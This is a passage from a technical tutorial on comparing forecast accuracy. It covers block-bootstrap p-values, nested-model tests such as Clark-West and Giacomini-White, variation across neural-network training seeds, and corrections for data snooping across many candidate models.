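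In practice, the modeller has to estimate $G$ and $\omega^2$ from the data. Politis and White's automatic rule finds the last lag before five consecutive autocorrelations lie within $\pm 2\sqrt{\log_{10} n / n}$, where it treats them as negligible. It then uses twice that many lags, giving less weight to the more distant ones. For 90 days the band is ±0.29. If the sample autocorrelations are 0.40, 0.16 and 0.06, only the first is outside it, and the rule gives a block length of three. According to the table, blocks of three days make the standard error about 18% too small. With the rule, nobody can choose the length to suit the result, but a short sample may not show the correlation that would call for longer blocks.

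Politis and White show that the rule can be unstable even with 500 observations. In one simulated AR(1) series with autocorrelation 0.3, the last important lag came out as 6. Requiring six negligible lags instead of five moved it to 12, and widening the band slightly moved it to 1. They advise looking at the plot of autocorrelations and, in a doubtful case like this one, choosing the small value. Hayfield and Racine's R function for the rule caps the block length by default at the smaller of $3\sqrt{n}$ and $n/3$, which is 29 days for a 90-day test. At that length, the test would contain only about three separate blocks.

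Another approach is to try several block lengths. Nguyen's Python package does this for the circular bootstrap, and Nguyen recommends reporting the largest p-value as the main result. This keeps a modeller from picking a favourable length, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects every length.

### From resamples to a p-value

The resampled means in the running example centre on the observed gap of 0.5 euros, but under the null hypothesis the expected gap is zero. To get a p-value, the modeller therefore recentres the means by subtracting 0.5 from each. The two-sided p-value is the share of recentred means that lie at least 0.5 from zero, which is about 25% if the bootstrap standard error is 0.43. Without recentring, about half the resampled means would be at least 0.5 in B's favour, however strong the evidence was.

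Adding one to both the count and the number of resamples is a common convention that keeps the p-value above zero. With 2,000 resamples, a p-value near 0.05 has a simulation error of about 0.005. More resamples reduce that error but add no information about the forecasts.

The simplest confidence interval, the **percentile interval**, runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled means. In the running example it would be about −0.34 to 1.34 euros, narrower than the −0.45 to 1.45 from the AR(1) formula. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) warns that this interval "badly under-covers in small samples", meaning it contains the true value less often than it should.

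A **studentised interval** allows for uncertainty in the standard error itself. The method divides each resample's recentred mean by a standard error calculated from that resample's own blocks, then uses the percentiles of these ratios in place of ±1.96. With nine blocks whose averages are roughly normal, the threshold rises to about 2.3, and the interval becomes about −0.55 to 1.55 euros. It is wider because nine block averages give a poor estimate of the variance.

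### Coverage in simulations

Shao and Politis simulated 10,000 series of 100 observations for each setting and measured how often 95% intervals, built with blocks of 3 to 16 observations, contained the true mean. When the autocorrelation was positive, the moving-block bootstrap intervals contained the true mean less than 95% of the time, and the shortfall grew as the autocorrelation increased from 0 to 0.8. Skewed errors and nonlinear processes made little difference.

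Shao and Politis attribute part of the block bootstrap's problem on short data to its theory, which treats the block as a negligible fraction of the sample. A 10-day block is 11% of a 90-day sample. At that fraction, a test between equally good forecasts no longer gives a p-value below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time. They therefore worked out how p-values are distributed at each fraction and replaced 0.05 with the appropriate cutoff. The calibrated intervals were slightly wider, and in most settings their coverage was closer to 95%.

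Studentising also helps. In the simulations of *A self-normalized approach to confidence interval construction in time series* (2010), studentised moving-block intervals had very good coverage at block lengths from 1 to 15. They were wider than the unstudentised intervals, which were about as narrow as those from the normal approximation.

RMSE comparisons can need far more than 100 observations because they depend on squared errors. *Improving Coverage Accuracy of Block Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (2008) estimated upper 95% bounds for the variance of a series with calm and turbulent stretches. The ordinary block bootstrap bound was above the true variance only 90% of the time with 500 observations and 89% with 1,000. Several corrected versions reached about 94% with 500.

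The bootstrap does not avoid the difficulties of the Diebold-Mariano test. Politis and White point out that the moving-block variance estimate is essentially the same as the Bartlett-window estimate, and ten-day blocks correspond to a window with nine lags. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026), which studies the coverage of prediction intervals, compared both approaches on series with strong memory and found that both substantially understated the uncertainty.

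### Ashley's two-stage bootstrap

A modeller can fit a simple time-series model to the errors and resample its random shocks instead of copying blocks. *Model-free Bootstrap for a General Class of Stationary Time Series* (2019) compared the two methods on three simulated processes. For one process, intervals based on an autoregression had close to 95% coverage with only 100 observations, clearly better than the block bootstrap. The autoregression lost that advantage on the other two, so the gain depends on whether the model fits the data.

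Ashley (1997), in *A New Technique for Postsample Model Selection and Validation*, used this approach for very short tests and added a second stage to measure how far the bootstrap itself can be trusted. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the ratio of the two models' MSEs, or another ratio such as that of their MAEs, on the real test period.
2. Fit an autoregression that predicts each model's error from the recent errors of both models. Its residuals come in pairs, one for each model.
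3. Generate 100 artificial test periods from this autoregression by drawing residual pairs at random. Keeping the pairs together preserves the correlation between the two models.
4. Treat each artificial period as if it were the real one, fit a new autoregression to it, and generate 2,000 further periods from that.
5. Divide each of the 2,000 ratios by the true ratio implied by the new autoregression. The share of these quotients at least as extreme as the ratio observed in step 1 is one estimate of the p-value.

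This gives 100 p-values instead of one. Ashley reports their median and the range of the middle 50. The division in step 5 is a form of recentring. Without it, the p-values would vary mainly because the 100 artificial periods have different true ratios, and the bootstrap would look much less reliable than it is. Ashley also corrects the fitted coefficients for bias, which is substantial in short samples.

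Ashley checked the method on simulated errors with an autocorrelation of 0.5. The middle range should contain the correct p-value half the time. For an MSE ratio whose correct p-value was 0.05, the range contained it in 9% of cases with 5 forecasts, 41% with 10, 46% with 20 and 50% with 40. Leaving a needed lag out of the autoregression cut the rate at 20 forecasts to 24%, while including an unnecessary lag did little harm. The second stage therefore works from about 20 forecasts if the autoregression includes the lags it needs.

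In Ashley's application, a model of US advertising spending that included past consumer spending had a 26% lower MSE over 20 quarters than one that didn't. An earlier test designed for long samples had given a p-value of 0.09, and the Diebold-Mariano test gave 0.28. The median bootstrap p-value was 0.24, with a middle range from 0.18 to 0.27. The MSE reduction would have had to be about 42% to be significant at the 5% level. Twenty quarters were too few for the bootstrap to give a firm conclusion, but it did show that the p-value of 0.09 was too low.

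### Sixteen quarters of wheat

The same two-stage bootstrap gave a much more favourable result in Ashley's wheat example, which compared two models' forecasts of domestic wheat consumption. Robledo, Zapata and McCracken had built both models. Over the 16 quarters from 1996 to 1999, the Kansas City model's MSE was 19% lower than the Chicago model's, and the middle range of the bootstrap p-values was 0.003 to 0.03.

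The result looked plausible. A 19% reduction in MSE is a ratio of about 1.23, and the critical ratio for errors this closely correlated was 1.14 in Ashley's simulations. The problem was an extreme error that both models made in the third quarter of 1996. By a t-test, the probability of such an outlier was 0.02% in each series.

Without that quarter, the reduction in MSE was 15% and the middle range of the p-values ran from 0.03 to 0.14. The two models' remaining errors were also less correlated, which raised the critical ratio to 1.26, while the observed ratio fell to about 1.18. Including the outlier had therefore strengthened the apparent evidence for the Kansas City model in two ways, by enlarging its advantage and by raising the correlation between the errors, which lowered the critical ratio.

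Ashley argues that no test could sensibly be applied to all 16 quarters, because every test assumes that the errors come from one distribution and the outlier probably came from a different one. If the outlier was instead an ordinary draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, Ashley accepts that a bootstrap would handle it correctly in a large sample, but 16 quarters are too few to show how often errors of that size occur. Resampling the quarters directly would omit the outlier from about 36% of the resamples and include it at least twice in 26%. Those proportions are based on its frequency in the sample, once in 16 quarters, but its true frequency could be once in ten years or once in fifty. Either way, the evidence for the Kansas City model depends heavily on a quarter in which both models failed badly.

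### Conditions that the test period lacked

The bootstrap resamples the observed days to estimate how much a score varies. It can repeat a mild April week several times, but it can't produce a January evening with high demand and no wind. A 95% interval from 90 spring days therefore describes the uncertainty about how the two models compare only in that kind of spring, even with perfectly chosen blocks.

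Resampling the shocks of a fitted autoregression has the same limit, since the shocks come from the observed errors. A parametric bootstrap instead draws them from an assumed distribution, so it can generate spikes larger than any in the record. *Confidence intervals for verification scores*, a guide from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, suggests this method for maps, where the correlation often extends over much of the area studied, but cautions that the right model can vary greatly from one variable or region to another. With two spikes in 60 days, the size and frequency of the simulated spikes would depend almost entirely on the modeller's assumptions.

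Suppose the 60-day test in the electricity example had contained no spikes. Model A would have been closer by exactly one euro every day, so every resample would give the same difference in MSE, −9, and the same RMSE ratio, 0.80. The bootstrap standard error would be zero at any block length, and the p-value would be as small as the number of resamples allowed. If each day independently has a one-in-thirty chance of a spike, about 13% of 60-day test periods would contain none, yet B would still have the lower RMSE over the long run.

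## When the claim is about models and not about one set of forecasts

The Diebold-Mariano test and the paired bootstrap need only two lists of forecast errors. Diebold designed the test that way because forecasts often come from surveys, market prices, expert judgement or a company's secret model, and an outsider can't reconstruct how the forecaster produced them. But people usually want to conclude that one model is better than another. A model's errors also depend on the amount of data used to fit it, the fitting method and, for a neural network, the random numbers used in training.

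### Better with how much data?

Suppose a price changes each day by 0.1 euros plus a random shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 euro. The "zero model" always forecasts no change. The "mean model" forecasts the average change over the last $R$ days. The zero model's forecasts are too low by 0.1 euros on average, so its expected MSE is $1 + 0.1^2 = 1.01$. The average of $R$ days has a sampling variance of $1/R$, so the mean model's expected MSE is $1 + 1/R$.

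| Training days | Expected MSE, zero model | Expected MSE, mean model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 1.001 |
| Unlimited | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The mean model correctly describes the price, but with 50 days of data it forecasts worse. *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) describes two families of tests, one based on work by Kenneth West in 1996 and the other on work by Giacomini and White. West's approach compares the models at the parameter values they would reach with unlimited data, so the mean model is better. Giacomini and White compare them with the parameters as actually estimated, so the answer depends on $R$, and at 100 days the models are equally good.

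### When estimation error can be ignored

West showed how to include parameter uncertainty in the standard error of the mean loss difference. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, summarise when this correction becomes negligible in long samples. One case is when the same loss is used to fit the models and to score them. Expected loss is then lowest, and nearly flat, around the best parameter value, so small estimation errors barely increase it. In the example, an estimate that is off by 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to the MSE.

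The correction matters if the loss used to fit the model differs from the loss used to score it. Least squares estimates the mean price, but the MAE is lowest for forecasts of the median, which is below the mean in a market with upward spikes. Estimation errors then raise or lower the MAE roughly in proportion to their size, which adds to its uncertainty.

Even with different losses, the correction is negligible if the test period is short compared with the training period. A test of ninety days after three years of training data roughly meets this condition, so the ordinary standard error is adequate for many short comparisons. None of this applies when one model contains the other.

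### Why the larger model starts behind

Two models are nested if the smaller is the larger with some parameters fixed, as the zero model is the mean model with its average fixed at zero. Let S be the smaller model and L the larger. Since L's error is S's error minus the difference between their forecasts, the squared-loss difference is

$$e_{S,t}^2 - e_{L,t}^2 = 2\,e_{S,t}\,(\hat y_{L,t}-\hat y_{S,t}) - (\hat y_{L,t}-\hat y_{S,t})^2$$

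If the extra parameters are useless, their true values are zero. S's error is then essentially an unpredictable shock, unrelated to the information either model used, so the first term averages about zero. The second term is negative whenever the forecasts differ. S therefore has the lower expected MSE, even though the two models would be identical with unlimited data. The difference comes from the error L adds by estimating parameters it doesn't need.

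Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, calculate that estimating one unnecessary average raises the MSE by about 10% with 10 training observations and about 1% with 100. The increase is larger with more extra parameters. In one simulation, they compared a forecast of zero with a regression on a useless predictor, fitted to the latest 120 observations. The zero forecast had the lower MSE over 144 forecasts 90.3% of the time. A lower MSE for the smaller model is therefore weak evidence that the larger model's extra variables don't matter.

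The Diebold-Mariano statistic also loses its normal distribution. As the training sample grows, the estimates of the useless parameters shrink towards zero and the two forecasts converge. The mean loss difference and its standard error then both approach zero, and their ratio need not be normal. Michael McCracken derived the distribution it follows instead. In 2001, Clark and McCracken published the distribution of a related statistic, which the adjustment described below also produces. For one-step forecasts whose errors have a constant variance, that distribution depends on the number of extra parameters, the length of the test period relative to the training period, and whether the modeller refits on a rolling window of fixed length or on an expanding one that keeps all past data.

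### The Clark-West adjustment

Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, remove the handicap by adding the squared difference between the forecasts back to the loss difference. The test has four steps:

1. At each forecast origin, fit both models to past data and record both forecasts.
2. When the actual value arrives, compute $f_t = e_{S,t}^2 - e_{L,t}^2 + (\hat y_{S,t}-\hat y_{L,t})^2$.
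3. Divide the mean of the $f_t$ by its standard error, allowing for autocorrelation if the forecasts are several steps ahead.
4. Conclude that the extra variables help if the result is above 1.282 (for a 10% test) or 1.645 (for a 5% test). The test is one-sided.

For example, if S forecasts 50, L forecasts 54 and the actual value is 53, the squared errors are 9 and 1 and the adjustment is 16, so $f_t$ = 9 − 1 + 16 = 24. By the algebra above, $f_t$ is also twice S's error times the difference between the forecasts, or 2 × 3 × 4. The statistic is therefore large when L tends to deviate from S in the right direction, even if it often deviates too far.

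The next table gives some of Clark and West's simulated false rejection rates at the 10% level. They based the artificial data on US stock returns and GDP growth and refitted the models on rolling windows.

| Simulated series | Horizon | Training window | Forecasts | No adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock returns | 1 month | 120 months | 120 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| Stock returns | 1 month | 120 months | 720 | 0.0% | 9.1% |
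| GDP growth | 1 quarter | 80 quarters | 40 | 1.5% | 9.4% |
| GDP growth | 1 quarter | 80 quarters | 160 | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Stock returns | 12 months | 120 months | 109 | 6.1% | 18.4% |
| Stock returns | 12 months | 120 months | 709 | 0.1% | 11.8% |
| GDP growth | 4 quarters | 80 quarters | 37 | 5.7% | 15.6% |
| GDP growth | 4 quarters | 80 quarters | 157 | 0.3% | 10.5% |

Without the adjustment, the test almost never shows that the larger model is better, and it does so even less often as the test period gets longer. The adjusted test rejects slightly too rarely for one-step-ahead forecasts. It rejects too often for year-ahead forecasts on short test sets, where there are fewer than ten non-overlapping forecast periods and the standard error is hard to estimate.

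The tests can also have low power. In simulations with an expanding window and 720 monthly forecasts per sample, a predictor truly lowered the MSE of stock-return forecasts by about 5%. The adjusted test detected this improvement in 26% of samples, and the unadjusted test detected it in 3%.

Clark and West also forecast US GDP growth for the 80 quarters from 1985 to 2004. The smaller model used the previous quarter's growth, and the larger one added an index of economic activity. With rolling windows of 67 quarters, the smaller model had an MSE of 3.89 and the larger one 3.93. The adjustment was 1.09, which raised the test statistic from −0.09 to 2.07, so the index was significant at the 5% level. The index contains information about growth, but switching to the larger model would not have reduced the MSE in those twenty years. A significant Clark-West result therefore supports the claim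 that the extra variables matter, but does not establish that the larger model forecasts better with the data at hand.

### Giacomini and White's test of forecasting methods

Giacomini and White compare forecasting methods, where a method is a model together with its fitting procedure and training window. The window must have a limited length so that estimation error does not shrink to zero as the sample grows. The forecasts of nested models then remain different, which avoids a non-normal distribution for the test statistic. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, a 2024 paper on sudden changes in forecast accuracy, uses the same set-up and lets the two methods have windows of different lengths.

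Their conditional test also uses a stricter null hypothesis. The loss difference must have an expected value of zero on each day given what was known the day before, so nobody could have predicted which method would do better. Lago and colleagues write the test as a regression of the loss difference on a constant and its own past values. With one past value, it is

$$d_t = \phi_0 + \phi_1 d_{t-1} + u_t$$

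The null hypothesis is that $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ are both zero, whereas the Diebold-Mariano test involves only the constant.

In the 90-day running example, the loss differences have a mean of 0.5 euros in B's favour and a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.4, so the fitted regression is roughly $d_t = 0.3 + 0.4\,d_{t-1}$. The slope has a standard error of about 0.1 and is clearly significant. The mean gap is not, so a test on the mean alone would miss this dependence on the previous day. After a day on which A did better by 2 euros, the predicted difference is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the forecaster should use A the next day.

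### Objections to the Giacomini-White test

Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that the conditional null hypothesis is almost never true. Under squared loss, the loss difference factorises:

$$d_t = (\hat y_{A,t} - \hat y_{B,t})\,(\hat y_{A,t} + \hat y_{B,t} - 2y_t)$$

Both forecasts are known at the forecast origin. If they differ, the expected value of the squared-error difference $d_t$ at that point is zero only if the expected value of $y_t$ lies exactly halfway between them. Estimated forecasts contain estimation errors, so the expected value of $y_t$ would have to shift with those errors to stay halfway.

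McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power*, found a contrived case in which the null hypothesis holds. One method always forecasts zero and the other forecasts the average of the last $R$ values. For the null to hold, the expected next value must be exactly half that average every day. McCracken also imagines inflation forecasts from Morgan Stanley, J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs. If Morgan Stanley's forecasts were conditionally as accurate as J.P. Morgan's and as Goldman Sachs's, J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs would have to issue identical forecasts.

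Testing a null hypothesis that is almost certainly false can still be useful if the test reveals how far from true it is. In McCracken's simulations, however, the test usually detected departures from the null less than 30% of the time with 25 to 175 forecasts, and rarely more than 70% of the time even with 1,000. A non-significant result on a short test set therefore does not show that the methods are equally good in all conditions.

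The weaker null hypothesis, that the methods have the same expected loss on average, can easily be true, as it is for the mean and zero models with 100 training days. Zhu and Timmermann show that the simplest Giacomini-White statistic is wrong for this hypothesis because it includes no autocovariances for one-step forecasts. Successive rolling windows share most of their data, so the loss differences are autocorrelated even if the shocks are independent.

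In one simulation with strongly skewed shocks, 100 forecasts and a window of three observations, the statistic wrongly found a difference between equally accurate methods 26% of the time at the 5% level. The Diebold-Mariano test with lags did so 20% of the time. Zhu and Timmermann prefer a block t-test, which splits the test period into $K$ blocks and runs an ordinary t-test on the block averages. With two blocks, it wrongly found a difference 6% of the time. They don't report its power, and with two blocks the t statistic must exceed 12.7 to reject equal accuracy. Using six blocks of 15 days in the running example would lower that threshold to 2.57, but shorter blocks leave more correlation between their averages.

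An expanding window still gives too many false rejections. In another of Zhu and Timmermann's examples, where one forecast is the average of all past values, a threshold of 1.96 gives 16% false rejections if the first window covers half the record and 25% if it covers a twentieth.

### Models that may share their useful predictors

Two models can also become nearly identical without being nested. Suppose one forecasts bond returns from past returns and industrial production, and the other uses past returns and employment. If only past returns matter, the two forecasts converge as the training sample grows. Such models are called overlapping, and the analyst can't know beforehand whether a pair overlaps.

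Corradi and colleagues found in simulations that the standard test rejects too rarely when the models overlap and too often when they don't. Their solution is to add random noise to the statistic. They draw $n$ independent values $\xi_t$ from a standard normal distribution and compute

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar d + \eta\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\xi_t}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2 + \eta^2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\xi_t^2}}$$

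where $\hat\omega^2$ is the estimated long-run variance and $\eta$ is a small number that shrinks as the sample grows. If the models differ, the noise is too small to matter. If they overlap, the loss differences are even smaller than the noise, which then gives the statistic its normal distribution. They choose $\eta$ from the data, balancing lost power against false rejections. The ordinary normal thresholds then apply in long samples.

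The drawback is that two people can test the same forecasts and reach different verdicts, because each draws different random noise. For overlapping models, one analyst in twenty will find a significant difference at the 5% level purely because of the draw. Corradi and colleagues suggest repeating the draw several times and rejecting the null hypothesis only if every p-value is below 0.05. Three draws lower the false-rejection rate for strongly overlapping models to about 0.01%, but they also reduce the test's power. The automatic choice of $\eta$ uses derivatives of the fitting criterion with respect to the parameters, which are easy to get for a regression but not for a large neural network.

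### One trained copy of a network

Modellers often train a network once and use it for the whole test period. Giacomini and White's test statistic can then grow without limit even though the methods are equally good on average. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) shows this with a counterexample to their claim that the statistic is normal in long samples.

The zero and mean models show how this can happen. With 100 training days, they have the same expected MSE, 1.01, averaged over all possible training samples. But each training sample gives one estimate of the mean, which then stays fixed. If the estimate is 0.15, the mean model's expected MSE on future data is 1.0025. If it is −0.05, the expected MSE is 1.0225. With normal shocks, the mean model has a lower expected MSE than the zero model in about 68% of training samples and a higher one in the rest. In either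 case, a long enough test period will show a highly significant difference between the fitted models, even though the two methods are equally accurate on average.

Networks add another source of variation, the random starting weights and the random order of the training data, both controlled by a number called the seed. Let $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ be the standard deviations of expected loss across seeds. If the modeller trains $K$ copies of each network and averages their losses, the standard error of the difference between the two methods is roughly

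$$\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2}{n} + \frac{\tau_A^2 + \tau_B^2}{K}}$$

In the running example, $\omega^2$ is 21. Suppose that each network's expected MAE varies by 0.4 euros across seeds.

| Copies of each network | Standard error, 90 test days (euros) | Standard error, 660 test days (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Unlimited | 0.48 | 0.18 |

With one copy of each model, the standard error can't fall below 0.57, however long the test period is. On the short test set, five copies of each remove most of the extra uncertainty, but adding more can't make up for having so few test days. A Diebold-Mariano test on one copy of each would give a standard error of about 0.48 for 90 days, because it treats the copies as fixed.

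A useful check is to compare separately trained copies of the same network, much as Geer compared the ECMWF weather model with a scientifically identical version. If two copies of model A differ as much as A and B do, comparing one copy of each can't show which method is better. A claim about a method needs an average over many training runs, like the one in Sitaula and Opitz's S&P 500 benchmark. Reporting only the best run would be a form of data snooping.

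Averaging the copies' forecasts instead of their losses produces an ensemble, which is a different method. Its MSE can't be higher than the average MSE of its members, because squaring penalises large misses disproportionately. Comparing an ensemble of copies of one network with a single copy of another therefore favours the ensemble.

Changing the seed leaves the training data the same, so it shows only part of the variation between fits. Refitting at different forecast origins changes the data, but slowly. If a modeller refits every day on the latest 730 days during a 90-day test, the first and last windows share 88% of their data, so the test covers little more than one training sample. Giacomini and White's theory assumes a test period many times longer than the window. A modeller with a short test period can repeat the whole comparison, including training, on several earlier periods.

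### Diebold's case for using the full sample

Diebold doubts that researchers should hold back data when comparing models, because a test on part of the record uses less information than a test on all of it. For nested linear regressions with normal errors, the most powerful test is the F-test, which uses every observation. Bayesian model comparison also uses the whole record.

Two popular criteria adjust a model's fit to the full record for its number of parameters, $k$. They are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

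$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L \qquad \text{BIC} = k\ln T - 2\ln L$$

Here $L$ is the highest likelihood the model can give the data, $T$ is the number of observations, and a lower value is better. For a linear regression with normal errors, Diebold shows that the AIC ranks models by their in-sample MSE multiplied by $e^{2k/T}$, and the BIC by the same MSE multiplied by $T^{k/T}$. With 100 observations, a model with five parameters has a lower AIC than a model with two only if its MSE is at least about 6% lower, and a lower BIC only if its MSE is at least about 13% lower.

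The AIC penalty offsets overfitting. With errors of variance $\sigma^2$, fitting $k$ useless parameters lowers the sum of squared errors on the training data by $k\sigma^2$ on average and raises it by the same average amount on an equally long new sample with the same inputs. Akaike got the idea for the $2k$ in the formula from the resulting gap of $2k\sigma^2$ between the two sums.

If the true model is among a fixed set of candidates, the BIC will almost certainly select it in a long enough sample. The AIC is better suited to finding a good approximation when the true model is not on the list, which Diebold considers the realistic case. Choosing the model with the lowest out-of-sample MSE has the same long-sample property as the BIC, but takes more work and probably does worse in short samples.

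### The reply from Hansen and Timmermann

Hansen and Timmermann's 2015 reply, *Comment*, defends out-of-sample tests as protection against searching through many models. Its argument relies on the handicap described above. A useless larger model tends to look better than the true model on the data it was fitted to and worse on new data, so it needs far more luck to win out of sample.

They measured this in simulations with 50 observations of pure noise. A regression on four useless predictors had a 5% chance of beating the true model by a set margin in sample. To reach the same 5% chance out of sample, a researcher had to try all 4,845 combinations of four predictors from a pool of 20. With a pool of 25, the chance of a false win in sample was above 70%. Diebold concedes in his published article that out-of-sample procedures may be harder to trick.

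This protection depends on comparing the raw loss difference with the usual thresholds, and Hansen and Timmermann point out that the Clark-West adjustment weakens it by compensating the larger model. Searching over start dates for the test period can also undo it. They accept that out-of-sample tests have little power for testing whether a parameter is zero, but find them appropriate for measuring how accurately a model forecasts. Such tests can also reveal periods when a model stopped working, which a single criterion for the whole record can hide. They recommend reporting in-sample and out-of-sample results together, since a model that does well out of sample after fitting poorly in sample has probably been lucky.

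The choice of test should depend on the claim. A full-sample test is better for finding out whether wind speed affects electricity prices at all. An out-of-sample comparison is more relevant to whether a model that uses wind speed, refitted each month on two years of data, would have reduced a trader's forecast errors.

### Models without a usable in-sample fit

Full-sample criteria need a likelihood and a meaningful count of parameters. We have neither for surveys and secret models. A neural network has a parameter count, but modellers usually stop training early or restrict the weights in other ways, so the count overstates how freely the network can fit the data. For a network with 10,000 weights and 1,000 observations, the AIC factor $e^{2k/T}$ is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so AIC would rank the network below almost any other model.

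Developers train large pretrained models on huge collections of other series, and users can then apply them to a new series without estimating any parameters from it. The new series' whole history therefore looks like test data. But the training collection may have contained public series, including popular benchmarks, and developers don't always publish its contents. A model trained on the test values can score well by reproducing them instead of forecasting.

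Data recorded after a model's training data end are safe to test on, provided nobody has tuned the model on them since. If the training data end in June and the comparison takes place in September, the clean test period lasts about three months at most. Private series that never left a company can provide a longer one.

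## Choosing among many candidates

The tests so far compare two models chosen before anyone saw their test scores. In practice, modellers often try many models or settings on the same test set and report the best one, which is called data snooping. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, calls it practically unavoidable with time series because there is usually only one record of the past.

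### How luck grows with the number of candidates

Suppose 20 candidates have the same expected loss as the benchmark, the model already in use. The modeller runs a one-sided test on each at the 5% level, so each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no improvement. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 do so is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. The chance that at least one candidate is wrongly judged better than the benchmark is therefore 64%.

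The tests are usually not independent, because every candidate looks better when the benchmark forecasts poorly. If the loss differences of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a false winner is about 34%, still nearly seven times the intended 5%.

The winner's apparent advantage also grows with the number of candidates. Each candidate's mean loss difference varies around zero with a standard error of $\omega/\sqrt{n}$. The best of $N$ independent candidates should therefore appear to beat the benchmark by about $E[\max_N]\,\omega/\sqrt{n}$, where $E[\max_N]$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. The table applies this to the electricity price example, where the long-run variance $\omega^2$ is 21.

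| Equally good candidates | Chance of at least one false winner | Expected best gap, 90 days (euros) | 365 days | 660 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.21 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1.57 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

On a 90-day test set, the best of 20 candidates that offer no improvement should appear to beat the benchmark by 0.90 euros, nearly twice the 0.5-euro gap in the original two-model comparison. A correlation of 0.5 between candidates reduces this to 0.64 euros. Most of the expected gap comes from the first few candidates, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than a third to it.

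### The minimum backtest length

Investors face the same problem when they choose a trading strategy by its backtest, a simulation of how it would have performed on past prices. They usually judge strategies by the annualized Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how long a backtest must be for a given number of trials. If a strategy has no skill and its returns are independent and normally distributed, its measured Sharpe ratio over $y$ years is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance $1/y$. The best of $N$ such strategies should therefore have a measured ratio of about $E[\max_N]/\sqrt{y}$. Setting this equal to a chosen value $S$ and solving for $y$ gives the minimum backtest length in years:

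$$\text{MinBTL} \approx \left(\frac{E[\max_N]}{S}\right)^2 < \frac{2\ln N}{S^2}$$

$$E[\max_N] \approx (1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{N}\right] + \gamma\,Z^{-1}\!\left[1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right]$$

Here $Z^{-1}[p]$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$, $\gamma$ is about 0.577 and $e$ is about 2.718.

For 45 trials, the two normal values are 2.01 and 2.40, so $E[\max_N]$ is 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40, or 2.24. Its square, 5.0, is the number of years of data at which the best of the 45 strategies should have a Sharpe ratio of 1 even if none has any skill. With two years of data, seven trials are enough to expect a ratio of 1. With one year, the best of ten trials should have a ratio of 1.57. A strategy with seven on-off settings has 128 versions, and the best should have a ratio above 2.6 after one year.

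Despite its name, the "minimum backtest length" is not a safe length for a backtest. After five years and 45 trials, there is still about a 44% chance that at least one useless strategy reaches a ratio of 1. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about nine years. Bailey and colleagues therefore call the minimum length a necessary but not sufficient condition. The formula also assumes independent trials, so it overstates the years needed when the strategies are similar. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with a method such as principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the variation.

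The same applies to forecasts. In the electricity example, the best of 20 equally good candidates would still appear 0.5 euros better than the benchmark after about 290 days.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The simplest corrections use only each candidate's separate p-value. The null hypothesis for each candidate is that its expected loss is no lower than the benchmark's. The aim is to keep the chance of wrongly declaring one or more candidates better than the benchmark at or below 5%.

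The Bonferroni method divides 0.05 by the number of candidates, $m$, and accepts only candidates with a p-value below $0.05/m$. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

Holm's method is less strict:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
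2. Compare the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. The candidates before it are the winners.

Suppose four candidates have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0125, so only the first candidate wins. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the second candidate also wins, because 0.015 is below 0.0167. The procedure stops at the third, because 0.03 is above 0.025. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer winners, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni.

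Both methods greatly reduce power. With 20 candidates, the first threshold is 0.0025, which corresponds to 2.81 standard errors. In the electricity example, a candidate needs an observed gap of 1.36 euros over 90 days to pass, compared with 0.79 euros for a one-sided test of a single candidate. Detecting a true gap of 0.5 euros with 80% power takes about 1,120 days instead of 520. Both methods are stricter than necessary if the candidates are similar, since they treat 20 nearly identical models as 20 separate chances of a false positive.

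### White's Reality Check

White's test takes the correlation between candidates into account. For candidate $k$, let $d_{k,t}$ be the benchmark's loss minus the candidate's loss on day $t$, so that a positive value favours the candidate. The null hypothesis is that even the best candidate is no better than the benchmark:

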